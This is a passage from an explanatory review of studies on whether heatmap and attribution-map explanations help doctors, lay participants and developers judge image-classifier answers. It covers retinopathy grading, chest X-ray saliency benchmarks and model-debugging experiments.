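A map is useful for judging an answer only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of dog pictures, and its maps mark the dog's head for 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. After seeing a marked head, the chance that the answer is right is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.81

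The map raises the chance that the answer is right by only one percentage point. If the maps marked the head for only 30% of the wrong answers, that chance would rise to 92%. The reader sees the same marked head in both cases, and it looks like a good reason to believe the answer. The reader can't tell how much confidence the map justifies without knowing how often the maps mark the head when the model is wrong.

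Explanations can also make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. If people accept an extra 10% of all answers and 80% of the answers are right, they gain 8 points of accuracy and lose 2. If only a third are right, they gain about 3 and lose about 7. The dog results fit this pattern. Showing people similar training pictures lowered their accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2% when most labels were wrong, but gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%, on ordinary dog pictures. Nguyen and colleagues confirm that people accepted more labels when they had an explanation, except with the main-object map. An experiment should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately.

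People also like having explanations. Participants in the HIVE studies said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

### Eye doctors with retinopathy heatmaps

Doctors have knowledge that most online participants lack. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten eye doctors to grade 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The doctors worked either unaided, with a chart of the network's scores for each grade, or with both the chart and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

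| | Unaided | Grades | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with moderate or worse disease whom doctors identified | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Other patients whom doctors correctly cleared | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had at least moderate disease, adding the heatmap to the grades would lead to about one more detected case and about five more false alarms. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

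The harm was clearer when the researchers scored the exact grade. Doctors who saw the model's grades and heatmaps were more accurate than unaided doctors for patients with retinopathy but less accurate for patients without it. One possible reason is that a heatmap has a brightest spot even when the eye is healthy, and a doctor may mistake that spot for a sign of disease. Most patients in a screening programme are healthy, so the loss of accuracy affects the larger group. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), a blog post by two of the researchers, mentions the gains in accuracy and confidence but not this loss. Both of its example cases compare unaided doctors with doctors who saw only the grades, so neither is evidence for heatmaps.

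Heatmaps did help in some situations. In an earlier summary of the study, by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), nine doctors chose the exact grade for patients with the disease 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the network's grades and 61.5% with heatmaps as well. The heatmaps were most useful when the network was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and when severe disease had signs that doctors often missed, such as laser scars. In these cases, knowing where to look helps because an eye doctor can recognise the sign once they see it.

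Expertise also affected how much doctors gained from the network. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, unaided general eye doctors were 46.3% accurate and unaided retina specialists 62.3%, while the network was 57.9% accurate. With help, the general doctors only matched the network, while the specialists did better than it. These figures don't separate the effect of heatmaps from that of grades.

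### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

A doctor may use a heatmap to locate an abnormality, though attribution methods were not designed for this. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how well seven methods locate abnormalities, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Grad-CAM. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images for comparison.

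Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average it overlapped with the reference outlines 26.6% less than the second group of radiologists did. The gap was 76.2% for lung lesions, but for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) Grad-CAM did 56.1% better than the radiologists. It did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes, partly because its map had a low resolution. The map was a 14 × 14 grid enlarged to fit an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered roughly 140 pixels in each direction.

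The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, scoring 0.969 where 1 is perfect. Yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues point out that their comparison can't show whether the network was using clues elsewhere in the image or the map misrepresented what it used, so a hospital might reject a good network because its map was wrong.

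A misplaced heatmap can still be a useful warning that the network's answer may be wrong. Grad-CAM's heatmaps tended to overlap more with the radiologists' outlines when the network was more confident, though the correlation was only 0.29. In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of bowel growths called polyps, four AI systems were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. Checking the heatmap's position can help a doctor catch errors that occur because a system used the wrong part of the image, but not errors where the system uses the right polyp and misclassifies it.

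### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies report large benefits but use designs that can't isolate the heatmap's effect. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already seen every image by the time they read it with a heatmap, and the study describes no condition in which they saw the network's answer without one. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) has the same problem, because its six intensive-care doctors read each X-ray unaided and then immediately again with a heatmap.

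A better design measures the effect of the answer separately from that of the explanation, as Sayres and colleagues did. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) had six eye doctors look for early retinopathy unaided, with the network's answer and confidence, and with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the most important regions. It reports that the network supports screening, although three of the six doctors were among its authors.

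Explanations in words may work differently from heatmaps, because a person can check a written reason against the text of a report but has to interpret a highlighted patch on a scan. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 lay people to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Participants received no AI help, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and explanations improved performance.

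One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) said a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw", though the experiments show that feeling confident can be a poor guide to accuracy. Other interviewees wanted to know why the system had reached its conclusion as well as where it had found something.

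### Do developers do better?

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that these are debugging tools for model developers, so doctors and online volunteers are the wrong people to test. The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues support this account of who used explanations at work. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also treats the developer as the user. It describes tests in which people try to spot wrong reasons behind a model's decisions, or choose between a faulty model and a sound one that performs about as well.

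There is less evidence on developers, and it is not very encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM made the right decision 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar training pictures. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance, and there was no group without explanations. The experts with Grad-CAM did no better than the lay people had.

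Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog pictures with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table shows the median ratings:

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
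|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background, a fault that the maps should reveal. Most noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. When the maps came from Integrated Gradients, this model's median rating was the same as the sound model's. The researchers caution that people know what dogs look like, and might rely more on maps where they can't check the predictions themselves.

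They also suggested that TCAV and influence functions might be better for debugging. But in 2022 Adebayo and colleagues found both kinds of method ineffective for detecting unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, but its test is automatic and doesn't show whether a person would notice the shortcuts.

None of these experiments let people edit the input and rerun the model, as the researchers did in the horse and COVID-19 cases. So testers who saw a highlighted background had to decide from the map alone whether it indicated a serious fault.
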